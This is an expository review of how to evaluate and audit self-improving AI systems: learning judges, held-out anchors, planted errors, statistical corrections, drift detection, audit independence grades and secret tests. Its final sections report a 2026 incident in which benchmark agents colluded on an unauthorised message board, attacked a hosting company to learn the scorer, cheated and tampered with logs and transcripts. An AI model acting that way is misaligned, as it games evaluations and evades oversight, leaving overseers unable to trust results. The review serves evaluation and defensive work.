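The labelled cases stay the same between stages. Only the adversarial cases change, and because they carry a quarter of the weight, replacing them can't change an evaluator's score by more than 0.25. The evaluators can still drift if the labels are noisy or biased. Good labels keep them accurate but also limit them to the standard that the labels express. Only automated panels graded the agents' papers and proofs, so it is unclear whether human experts would see the same improvement.

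### The case for an evaluator that learns

Freezing the evaluator also has a drawback. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a proposer can improve only until its answers differ in ways the judge can't recognise, after which the judge's scores no longer provide useful guidance. In their system, a challenger writes tasks that the solver does badly on, the solver learns to earn higher scores from the judge, and the judge trains on pairs of answers from the other two.

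J-Zero uses two assumptions to decide which answer in a pair is better, because letting the judge decide could reinforce the judge's own biases. It assumes that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer the tasks. It also assumes that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one the solver wrote in a single step.

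With a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, J-Zero improved for ten rounds. A version with a frozen judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off:

| Benchmarks | Untrained model | Frozen judge | Learning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement, 7.8 of the 9.5 points on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones, came without any training of the judge. Training the judge added the rest. When Chu and colleagues used a smaller judge, training it also helped, by 0.6 and 2.8 points.

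The assumptions behind the judge's training data were unreliable at first. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked the first-round pairs, it preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of cases, but agreed with the preference for the solver over the challenger in 88%. The judge trained on equal numbers of both types, so only about 55% of its first training pairs matched Opus's preferences. The assembled answers first won more than half the time in the fourth round, and later won 70 to 80% of the time.

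Even so, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain was largest, almost five points, on pairs where the worse answer is written in a more impressive style. This is evidence that training an evaluator inside a loop doesn't have to ruin it. But the judge started out as a strong reward model trained on outside data, and it received only eight training steps per round. Either fact might have protected it from the bad labels.

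The headline results deserve some caution because Chu and colleagues used the same benchmarks to choose which version to report and to score it. They stopped each method when its average benchmark score began to fall and reported the best version. A Qwen model also graded some of the open-ended answers, and model judges often give higher scores to answers from their own family, although this would also have helped the version with the frozen judge. With a Llama model as the solver, J-Zero gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones. None of the tests measured how often the solver and judge agreed on a wrong answer, the measurement that revealed the problem in Dr. Zero.

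Evaluators can also learn from results that the models in the loop don't produce. *Janus* (2026) searches for good designs in fields where real tests take a lot of resources. Evaluators that need fewer resources choose which designs to test, and the system refits them to the real results as it goes. Without this refitting, the final results were 5 to 34% worse. *JET* (2026) improves a judge on cases with known scores, checks it on others, and then freezes it before the agent starts adapting to its feedback.

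The shop could follow the same order. Its lawyer would mark a batch of the agent's answers, and the shop would retrain the judge on them, then keep the judge fixed while the agent tried its next set of rewrites. This could rid the judge of the "at most" misreading, provided the batch includes cases where the customer has exactly three items. The lawyer would need other cases to check whether it had worked.

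## What can held-out anchors reveal, and how many are needed?

The lawyer's other cases would serve as anchors, provided the loop never sees them. To measure how good the agent is, the shop can have the current agent answer the anchor questions, and the lawyer then marks the answers. To check whether the judge has changed, the shop can save some old answers with the lawyer's marks and have the judge mark them again from time to time.

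### Where the correct answers come from

Experts often disagree about the correct answers, even though they are the obvious people to supply them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had AI agents handle 2,160 simulated conversations with airline and retail customers, in which the agents could change bookings and orders subject to a written policy. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but only 65% of the time on whether it had followed the policy. After they met to clarify the policy criterion and judged again, they agreed on it 74% of the time. Most of that agreement could have come from chance, because both said "yes" so often (κ was only 0.31). Labellers who didn't know each other might have agreed even less.

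A program can instead compare the final state of the database with the correct one. This check matched the final human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 82% of cases, compared with 58% for a language-model judge that read the transcript. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it shouldn't have made. The judge passed all 11, even when given the policy document. A much simpler program, whose only information about the task was whether it called for any change, caught all 11.

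But a program that checks only the final state misses how the agent got there. In a study of the same airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, which Im cites, 8 to 17% of the agent's changes broke the policy even though the database ended up correct. The person who specifies the correct final state can also make mistakes.

Later outcomes, such as a customer's complaint, can expose problems that a judge overlooks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 answers that users had criticised and had models revise them with and without the user's comment. The larger model dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. When only the revision written with the comment solved the problem, a strong judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.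 These figures are uncertain because a model decided whether each revision had solved the problem, and its decisions on real conversations agreed poorly with a human check (κ = 0.24).

Complaints are also selective. In the same study, a model classified only 48% of them as applying to everyone who might ask the question, and the rest as reflecting personal wishes. People also don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. If the shop's agent wrongly turns away a customer with three items, the customer may believe the agent.

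### Planting errors on purpose

A tester can also insert known errors and count how many the evaluator catches. Nobody has to label these cases, because the tester already knows what is wrong with them. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a test with 553 faults planted in the evidence for research claims. A conventional program found all of them, while two language-model judges given the same evidence found 62% and 58%.

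The test also needs sound cases, because a judge that rejects everything will catch every planted error. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), the pipeline's checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, but the review models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. *EngTrace* (2025) uses a stricter count for engineering calculations. It shows each judge the same step with and without a planted error, separately, and counts the error as caught only if the judge flags the altered version and not the original. When the planted error misstated a rule without changing any number, the four judges labelled at most about a third of the steps as errors.

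Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to questions about a database. Its judge-based checks withheld 70 to 90% of planted errors, but the system withheld only 44% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it barely distinguished real errors from correct answers.

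This gap matters most for shared errors. A tester who shares the misreading won't think to plant it, and a model's own mistakes look plausible to similar models, while planted ones may not. An evaluator that does poorly on planted errors is weak, but one that does well may still miss the errors the proposer actually makes.

### Why the agreed cases need checking

People often review only the cases on which two models disagree, but this can miss errors that the models share. In *The record is part of the task* (2026), two text classifiers read different accounts of the same events and agreed on 88.7% of cases. When they agreed, they were right 93.1% of the time. Combining the two gave the right answer in 90.2% of all cases. Reviewing only the disagreements would therefore have missed about six in ten of the combination's errors.

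Reviewing disputed cases is still the fastest way to correct errors, since the combination was wrong on about a third of them and only 7% of the others. Measuring the errors that remain also requires checking a random sample of the agreed cases. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) adopts this principle for legal and medical content and never closes a case just because two models agree. Gong and colleagues likewise call for independent tests of updates that a self-improving system has already accepted.

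If false agreement occurs in a fraction r of cases, the chance that m random cases contain none is (1 − r)^m. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the sample needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

The last column of the table gives the approximate sample size needed to measure the rate to within half its value, for example 4% give or take 2 percentage points.

| Rate of false agreement | Cases to see at least one | Cases to measure the rate |
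|---|---|---|
| 8.8% (Dr. Zero, larger model) | 33 | 160 |
| 6.1% (Dr. Zero, smaller model) | 48 | 240 |
| 4% (the shop's "at most" rule) | 74 | 370 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,500 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,100 |

The lawyer's 60 questions would have a 91% chance of including at least one "at most" case. The lawyer could also sample only answers that the judge has passed, because every false agreement is among them. At a pass rate of 79%, this reduces the 74 cases to 58.

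If the lawyer finds no false agreement in m cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/m, with 95% confidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports 40 checks of an AI code reviewer's results with no disagreements, and acknowledges that a disagreement rate of 7% is still possible. The checker was a second model, so even many more checks without a disagreement would provide little evidence about errors that the models share.

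An audit can find more errors per case by concentrating on suspicious categories, but it then checks few cases in the categories that look clean. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) audits the tasks of a cybersecurity benchmark. Two rounds of labelling by language models had agreed on 1,400 tasks, and reviewers examined 90 of them, mostly from categories where problems seemed likely. They found two wrong labels, both among the 25 tasks they examined from a category of 149. Applying that rate to the whole category suggests about 12 wrong labels, or 0.85% of the 1,400 tasks. The paper rightly does not treat this as an upper limit. The reviewers checked only 65 of the other 1,251 tasks, and even if those 65 had been a simple random sample, they could have missed up to 58 more wrong labels.

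Repeating a test on the same case doesn't add a case. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But those runs covered only 24 flawed models, each tested three times, and the three runs always gave the same result. With 24 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 80 to 99%, whereas 72 separate cases would have narrowed the range to about 88 to 99%.

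### Correcting a judge's average

A judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply but may be systematically wrong, while a lawyer is more reliable but can mark only a few hundred. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. The judge marks all the cases, and the lawyer's marks on the anchors show how far the judge's average is off. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proved that the resulting margins of error are valid whatever kind of model makes the predictions.

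Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and passes 80%. The lawyer marks a further 300, chosen at random, and compares the results with the judge's. The judge has wrongly passed 10% of the 300 and wrongly failed 2%, so its pass rate is eight points too high:

corrected rate = 80% − (10% − 2%) = 72%.

The margin of error depends on both samples. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the variance, which can be written as

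p(1 − p)/n + [a + b − (a − b)²]/m,

where p is the judge's pass rate on n cases, and a and b are the shares of wrong passes and wrong fails, which the m anchors estimate. Here that is 0.16/10,000 + 0.1136/300, or about 0.00039. The standard error is its square root, 2.0 points, so the 95% margin is about 4 points either way.

The lawyer's 300 marks alone would also give an estimate of 72%, but with a margin of about 5 points. To match the precision of the combined estimate without the judge, the lawyer would have to mark about 510 answers. Having the judge mark more than 10,000 answers would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the anchors.

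A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than using no judge at all. If the judge were wrong on a quarter of the cases, equally often in both directions, the margin would grow to 5.7 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's marks by a weight λ, both in the large sample and in the correction. Setting λ = 1 gives the method above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable choice guarantees a variance no larger than that of an estimate from the human marks alone. In the first example, the best λ is about 0.75, which reduces the margin only from 3.9 to 3.7 points.

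The method works even if the judge and the agent share errors, because the lawyer's marks reveal them. But the correction is valid only for the agent whose answers the lawyer marked. With the smaller model in Dr. Zero, for example, a correction measured in the first round would have missed almost six points of wrong passes by the third round.

Small gains are also hard to confirm. If the shop measured its first and latest pages in this way, each with 300 separate anchors, the margin of error for the difference would be about 5.5 points, more than the rise from 74% to 79%. Using the same questions for both versions would narrow the margin, though Hu and Tang's check on 64 shared cases still left a typical error of 5.7 points for a single loop.

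### Auditors who follow their suspicions

Random samples are slow to expose a problem that affects few customers. A lawyer who suspects such a problem would rather look where she expects to find it and stop when she has seen enough. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. If she recalculates the result after every case and can stop at any time, she will eventually get a significant result even for a faultless system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that remains valid however the auditor chooses her cases and whenever she stops.

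The auditor looks for a *failure mode*, a group of cases that makes up at least a certain share of the total (5% in the experiments) and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold q. She starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In each round she picks a group, bets that the system's accuracy on it is γ, a value below q, and then draws a case from the group at random. A right answer from the system multiplies her stake by γ/q, and a wrong answer multiplies it by (1 − γ)/(1 − q).

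If the system meets the threshold in every group, no betting strategy makes the stake grow on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop and report a failure mode when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Suppose the shop requires 85% accuracy, and the lawyer suspects that the agent does worse on questions about limits and bets that its accuracy on them is 50%. Each wrong answer then multiplies her stake by 3.3, and each right answer by 0.59. If the agent gets every "at most" question wrong, three cases raise the stake to 37, which ends the audit. If it gets half of them wrong, five wrong and five right answers raise the stake to 29. The shop would need to set the minimum group size at 4% or less before the audit, because "at most" questions make up 4% of the total. The lawyer also has to read the rule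 correctly herself.

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, using a simulated system that was weak in chemistry. An automatic auditor used earlier results to predict where the system would fail and chose the next cases accordingly. It found failure modes far more often than auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan. The most successful version also learned how much to bet and allowed for a period of searching before it found the weak group. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start needed as few as 15 to 25 cases. When there was no failure mode, none of the methods reported one.

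They then audited a real system that extracts information such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the automatic auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given a list of them.

Passing an audit requires a separate bet in the opposite direction. This bet can start only after the auditor has had a set number of cases (40 in the main experiments) to search for a weakness. A pass means only that this auditor's strategy didn't lead to a group below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any existing failure mode, and only as the number of search cases grows without limit. In their experiments, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems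 that had a failure mode.

The method can't estimate average accuracy, because the auditor seeks out difficult cases. The shop would still need random anchors to estimate it. The guarantee also covers only the version under audit. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions in response to the findings, the lawyer has to start again with a stake of 1 and new cases.

### How anchors wear out

Once an anchor's result influences development, the anchor is effectively part of the evaluation set. If the shop changes the instructions until the agent gets the lawyer's "at most" questions right, a good score on them no longer shows that the agent has learned the rule. The agent may have picked up a new error that those questions don't detect, as Chauhan and colleagues' model did.

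Anchors can become less reliable after revealing very little information. With 300 anchors, the inequality from Blum and Hardt puts a single score within about 8 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. If the set has already been used for ten yes-or-no decisions about what to keep, the margin widens to 13 points. An error budget like the one REUSE applies can account for this loss but can't restore the anchors.

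The shop could protect or renew its anchors in several ways:

| Method | What the shop does | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | Opens the whole set once, when development ends | Development can't adapt to the set | The shop discovers errors late |
| Single use | Has the lawyer label a new batch for every check | Every result is fresh | 48 cases a month come to 576 a year |
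| Rotation | Uses several batches in turn | Each batch wears more slowly | All batches wear out eventually |
| Replacement | Retires some cases after each check and adds new ones | The set keeps up with customers' questions | The cases that remain continue to wear |

Rotation also makes trends hard to see. If the shop used a different batch of 75 questions each quarter, an unchanged agent with a true accuracy of 72% could easily score up to 14 points higher or lower from one quarter to the next by luck. Replacement reduces this problem because the shop can compare results on the questions that two successive sets share.

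Small single-use batches are probably the best choice for routine checks, with a larger sealed set for the final result. Used anchors can become development cases for the agent, or the shop can save the agent's old answers to them and use these to monitor the judge. Old answers suit this purpose because nothing the agent learns later can change them. The monitoring works only if the shop doesn't train the judge on that material.

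### Did the agent change, or the judge?

Suppose the judge gave the agent 74% in January and 79% in June, but the judge's supplier updated it in the meantime. If the shop has saved the January answers, it can have the June judge mark them again. Suppose they now get 77%. The rise then splits into

79% − 74% = (79% − 77%) + (77% − 74%).

The judge has become three points more lenient, and only two points come from the agent. The shop could also keep the January version of the agent and run it on June's questions. If neither the judge nor the January agent has changed, and that agent scores lower than it did in January, the questions have become harder.

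*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous test. While a judge marks a stream of new answers, it also regularly re-marks old answers that have fixed human labels. A change in the product can't affect these marks, so a change in their average suggests that the judge has changed. The evidence accumulates as the lawyer's stake does, and the developer can check it after every result.

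In simulated streams of 1,200 answers, Li replaced the judge with a newer version that was up to seven points more lenient. With 50 anchors and one repeat marking for every 20 new answers, the test detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one repeat marking for every five new answers, it detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other.

With too few anchors, a developer can also mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. In another experiment, the judge became much stricter while the product stayed the same. With 50 anchors and infrequent repeats, the product alarm went off long before the anchors could show the cause, and the test wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With the larger set, this never happened on that dataset. Li also tried what the paper describes as standard industry practice, a 5% significance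 test recalculated after every result. It raised false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Freezing the judge avoids these problems but leaves others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge needn't be very capable to detect a change between two versions of a model, because errors that stay the same cancel out in the comparison. But they don't cancel if a loop has moved towards answers that the judge wrongly passes. The paper acknowledges that the judge can't detect changes in its blind spots, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

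A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues that compared successive sizes of one judge model and successive releases of another. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved accuracy. So the shop should check an updated judge against the lawyer's marks before relying on it.

When people judge answers, side-by-side comparisons are more stable than verdicts on a single answer. The voters in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* became harsher towards unchanged models, but the stronger model's share of the 2024 votes that named a winner didn't change. To find out whether the agent has improved since January, the shop could show reviewers the old and new answers together, without saying which is which.

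### When the anchor is wrong, or nobody can check

Wrong labels limit what anchors can measure. If the lawyer marks 3% of the 300 anchors wrongly, always in the same direction, the corrected rate of 72% is off by three points, and adding more anchors wouldn't fix it. The problem is worse for rare errors. Among 598 cases with a false-agreement rate of 0.5%, about three are real false agreements. If the lawyer wrongly marks 1% of the cases as failures, about six more will only look like false agreements. A second expert should therefore check each apparent false agreement before the shop acts on it.

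Agreement among models can help find faulty labels but can't prove that a label is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) describes an audit of MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, or 8.9%, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the official answer. Some of these official answers are probably wrong. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, so their agreement could also be a shared error. The audit uses this agreement only to decide which questions people should check first. If the models' answers replaced the official ones, the benchmark would count every shared error as correct.

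Labels that appear independent may come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges on 54 collections of code, of which experts scored only 15. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, which the paper acknowledges is a real weakness. Human labels have faults too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites research showing that people give too much weight to apparent authority and overlook false statements, and a judge trained on their labels learns these habits.

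For some tasks, nobody can tell in a reasonable time whether an answer is right. Developers can still plant errors, check individual steps or wait for the outcome, but none of these shows how often the proposer and evaluator currently agree on a wrong answer to the whole task. Developers could also measure how the evaluator's error rate rises with difficulty on tasks that experts can still check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found such a rise using planted errors. A model compared two revisions, only one of which had corrected the error. It chose the right one 88% of the time when it could also correct the error without help, but only 72% of the time when it had needed a user's comment to do so. If this pattern holds more widely, error rates measured on checkable tasks will underestimate those on harder tasks, and adding anchors from the easier tasks won't show by how much.

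## How should outside audits be organised?

However good its anchors are, the shop still decides which answers its lawyer marks, which results to publish, and whether to renew her contract next year. An outside audit takes some of these decisions away from the shop, but the auditor may use a judge model with the same blind spots as the agent, or rely on logs that the shop could have edited.

### Three grades for one audit

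Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Model, prompts, tools and hosting | The system itself |
| 1 | A second team with the same boss | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider |
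| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party chooses and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before they enter the log |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No trained component, and separate access to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose the shop hires a respected firm to check logs held by the model's provider, and the firm uses the same model and tools as the shop's agent. The audit earns a 2 for control, a 0 for shared components and a 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. If the shop won't disclose which model its agent uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

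A person who repeats a check by hand shares no technical components with the agent. But auditors increasingly use AI assistance, which can weaken this independence. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people look for failures in AI shopping assistants. The share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2% when AI agents helped, but the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. If the shop's auditor worked like this, with an assistant built on the same model as the shop's agent, her signature would add little independence in the engineer's sense.

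The evidence grade covers tampering, but a genuine record can still be incomplete. A company that applied the scheme to its own records of 3,413 web addresses had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the page. A signature on such a record would prove only that nobody had changed what was recorded. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it leaves out.

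### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure comes from a model with assumed parameters, and they did not measure it on any real audit. For a fault that the audited system has missed, the model gives

Pr(audit finds and reports it) = d · c · e.

Here c is the chance that the auditing agent catches the fault, d is the chance that the team then reports it, and e is 1 if the evidence would reveal the fault and 0 otherwise. The estimate for the internal audit assumes that d = 0.6, that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of these misses have a common cause (the beta factor). These assumptions make c about 9.9%, so with e = 1 the product of the three terms is 5.9%. Varying the common-cause share from 80% to 95% and d from 0.4 to 0.8 gives results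 between 2.0% and 15.7%.

The model also leaves out anything the human team might find on its own, and it includes no penalty for false alarms. Its comparisons between audits are more useful than its percentages. The next table gives an audit's chance of detecting whichever of four types of fault it handles worst. One of the four is an operator editing the log afterwards.

| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Overall grade | Worst-case detection |
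|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Grade 2 on every scale | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Internal team, separate components, hardware-backed records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, separate components, hardware-backed records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

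The two zeros don't depend on the assumed percentages. If an operator can rewrite the log without leaving a trace, an auditor who relies on that log won't notice the change, however independent she is.

The other rows are less certain because the top grade for components assumes a mix of models from different suppliers plus a conventional program that checks facts directly. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated the results if the program helps only with the faults it was written to check. The figure in the last row then falls from 77.3% to 45.8%, and the figure for the internal team with separate components falls from 51.6% to 30.6%, well below the audit with grade 2 throughout. So the model isn't enough to decide whether a shop should spend its money on an outside firm or on better technical separation.

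### Should the weakest grade decide?

The argument for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved good report has to defeat only one safeguard. An auditor under the developer's control can approve anything, an auditing model with the same blind spots as the model it audits will miss the same faults, and false records can support any conclusion. But using the lowest grade assumes that a 2 on one scale is as strong as a 2 on another, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their scales don't guarantee this.

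The rule of taking the lowest of the three grades was tested on all 64 combinations of grades against the model's worst-case detection, with both put on a common scale. The lowest grade overstated the protection in 27% of combinations, while the average of the three grades overstated it in 92%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 16%, but understated it more often than the lowest grade did (34% against 23%). The three rules were almost equally good at ranking audits from worst to best.

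This is a weak test because it uses the same model, which multiplies its three factors and so gives any rule that punishes a single bad grade an advantage over an average. Even so, ranking audits by their lowest grade produced some errors. In pairs of audits with different overall grades, the higher-graded audit had better worst-case detection 70.5% of the time, the same detection 24.2% of the time and worse detection 5.4% of the time. Two audits with an overall grade of 1 can differ by more than 50 points, as the table shows. The lowest grade is therefore a good warning of a serious gap but a poor pass mark, so an auditor should publish all three grades, as the protocol requires.

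### Why a secret test gives better incentives

None of the three grades shows whether the developer knew what the audit would test. The methods for reusing an evaluation set stop a proposer from fitting its product to particular cases, but not to the kinds of task on a test. If a consumer association announces that it will test shop agents on returns and deliveries, a company that makes such agents has a reason to neglect warranties, even if it never sees a test question.

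Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, treat auditing as a game. The evaluator announces how it will test, the developer then chooses a system, and the evaluator draws the tasks last. Each side knows only some of the tasks that matter to the public, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer does best by training for that list. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by choosing the system θ with the highest value of

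E[f(θ)], with f drawn from π,

where f(θ) is the system's score on task f, and π describes how likely the developer thinks each task is to come up. A developer who suspects that warranties are on the list will prepare for them, even if the association never thought of warranties. The evaluator can therefore encourage work on tasks it doesn't know about.

This depends on the developer's beliefs. Let μ describe how much each task really matters. Truong and colleagues prove that the chosen system falls short of the best possible one by at most

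4B · TV(μ, π),

where TV measures how far π is from μ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and B is the largest difference between any two systems' scores on a single task. Since the shortfall can't exceed B in any case, the bound is informative only if TV is below ¼. A secret test gives no such assurance if the developer has a badly mistaken idea of what might be on it.

### How the secret leaks, and what it costs to keep

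Auditors and developers usually meet more than once. Suppose the evaluator uses k tasks in each round and reveals them afterwards. The developer gradually learns which tasks the evaluator favours and can neglect the rest. If the developer started with accurate beliefs and there are N tasks in all, the bound on the shortfall after t rounds is

4B · kt / (kt + N).

It stops being informative once the developer has seen about a third as many tasks as exist. The evaluator can delay this by using fewer tasks per round, but the scores then depend more on which tasks happen to come up. If scores on the n tasks on the evaluator's list have variance σ², the variance of a k-task average is

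(σ²/k) · (n − k)/(n − 1).

The table shows the results of both formulas for 400 tasks, 90 of which the evaluator knows, assuming that a system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks.

| Tasks per round | Standard deviation of the score | Rounds before the bound stops being informative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 133 |
| 4 | 9.8 points | 33 |
| 16 | 4.6 points | 8 |
| 32 | 2.9 points | 4 |

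Using one task per round keeps the test secret for a long time, but the score is nearly useless for choosing between two products. Increasing the number to 32 gives customers a usable score, but the developer soon learns what to expect from the test.

New questions of the same kinds don't solve this problem, because the developer still learns from them which kinds matter. The evaluator has to change the mix of tasks, adding those it has neglected. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these through users' complaints, incident reports and reviews of what the test covers. They simulated the process with data from 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, and an evaluator who knew about only four of eight skills. Without corrections, the shortfall grew over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. With corrections, it rose at first and then declined.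 All of these shortfalls were well under one point on a 100-point scale, so the simulation supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show that it matters much in practice.

Corrections also take work. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM leaderboard added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. The public can't easily check a secret test, so an unfair or faulty one may stay in use longer than a published one.

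In late 2025, CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, suggested a compromise in which evaluators publish transcripts for a representative part of a test and keep the rest as a held-out set. Published transcripts have already proved useful for SWE-bench. When people discovered a loophole in the benchmark, outsiders could assess how much it had affected the results because the leaderboard stores the logs of its submissions. If a test has to stay entirely secret, the evaluator can still publish the test's settings and explain how it looked for cheating.

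In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that the developer promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's questions or the system's answers without the auditor's consent. The auditor can add distinctive marker text to the questions, which may later reveal whether a model has been trained on them. They also recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that neither side can adjust the standard afterwards.

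### Agents that went after the scorer

A developer's promises don't help if the system under test breaks into the evaluator. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The news site The Decoder at first reported OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to steal solutions to a benchmark.

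METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises their August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, which included attempts to tamper with logs.

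These agents searched directly for information about the scorer, which statistical guarantees such as REUSE's don't cover. The evaluator therefore has to run the scorer on a separate system that the agents can neither read nor change, and that accepts only their finished answers. This separation also has to hold when many agents work together, since putting each agent in its own sandbox didn't stop them from cooperating.

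CAISI had recommended several such precautions months before the attack. It advised evaluators to prevent agents from editing any file that affects the score, add checks that the agents don't know about, and limit internet access to what the task needs. CAISI now runs its own coding tests entirely offline. It also recommends stating the rules precisely and enforcing them, because otherwise a model that ignores the rules may outscore a more capable model that follows them.

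CAISI has several AI models review the transcripts for cheating that gets past these barriers, then combines their judgments. The reviews became more reliable when CAISI gave the models the intended solution to each task. People still inspect some of the transcripts, which matters because different models may miss the same cheating.

The Hugging Face case exposes a weakness in this approach. noze reports spoofing in 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. When an agent can influence its own transcript, that transcript is the lowest grade of evidence, and even a careful reader may see only what the agent chose to show. The evaluator needs a second record to compare with the first, made by a system the agents can't reach.

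### Close access or distance?

An outsider who tests only released products would not have seen this incident, because it happened during OpenAI's internal testing. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow. These evaluators could examine unreleased models, talk to staff and look into an incident while the records are fresh.

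METR's investigation gives some idea of how an outside audit might work. According to the report's opening text, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They were not paid for the work, according to noze. Close access helped them give a more detailed account of the agents' motives than OpenAI had first given. But OpenAI hosted the investigation and could redact the report. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

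On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, the investigation would probably score 2 for control, because METR is a separate organisation but had no enforceable right of access. It would probably score only 1 for evidence if it relied on ordinary logs that OpenAI held. An embedded evaluator would face the same limits unless the contract or the law changed them. A longer stay would help her notice when something was missing, but she would also have more to lose if the company ended the arrangement.

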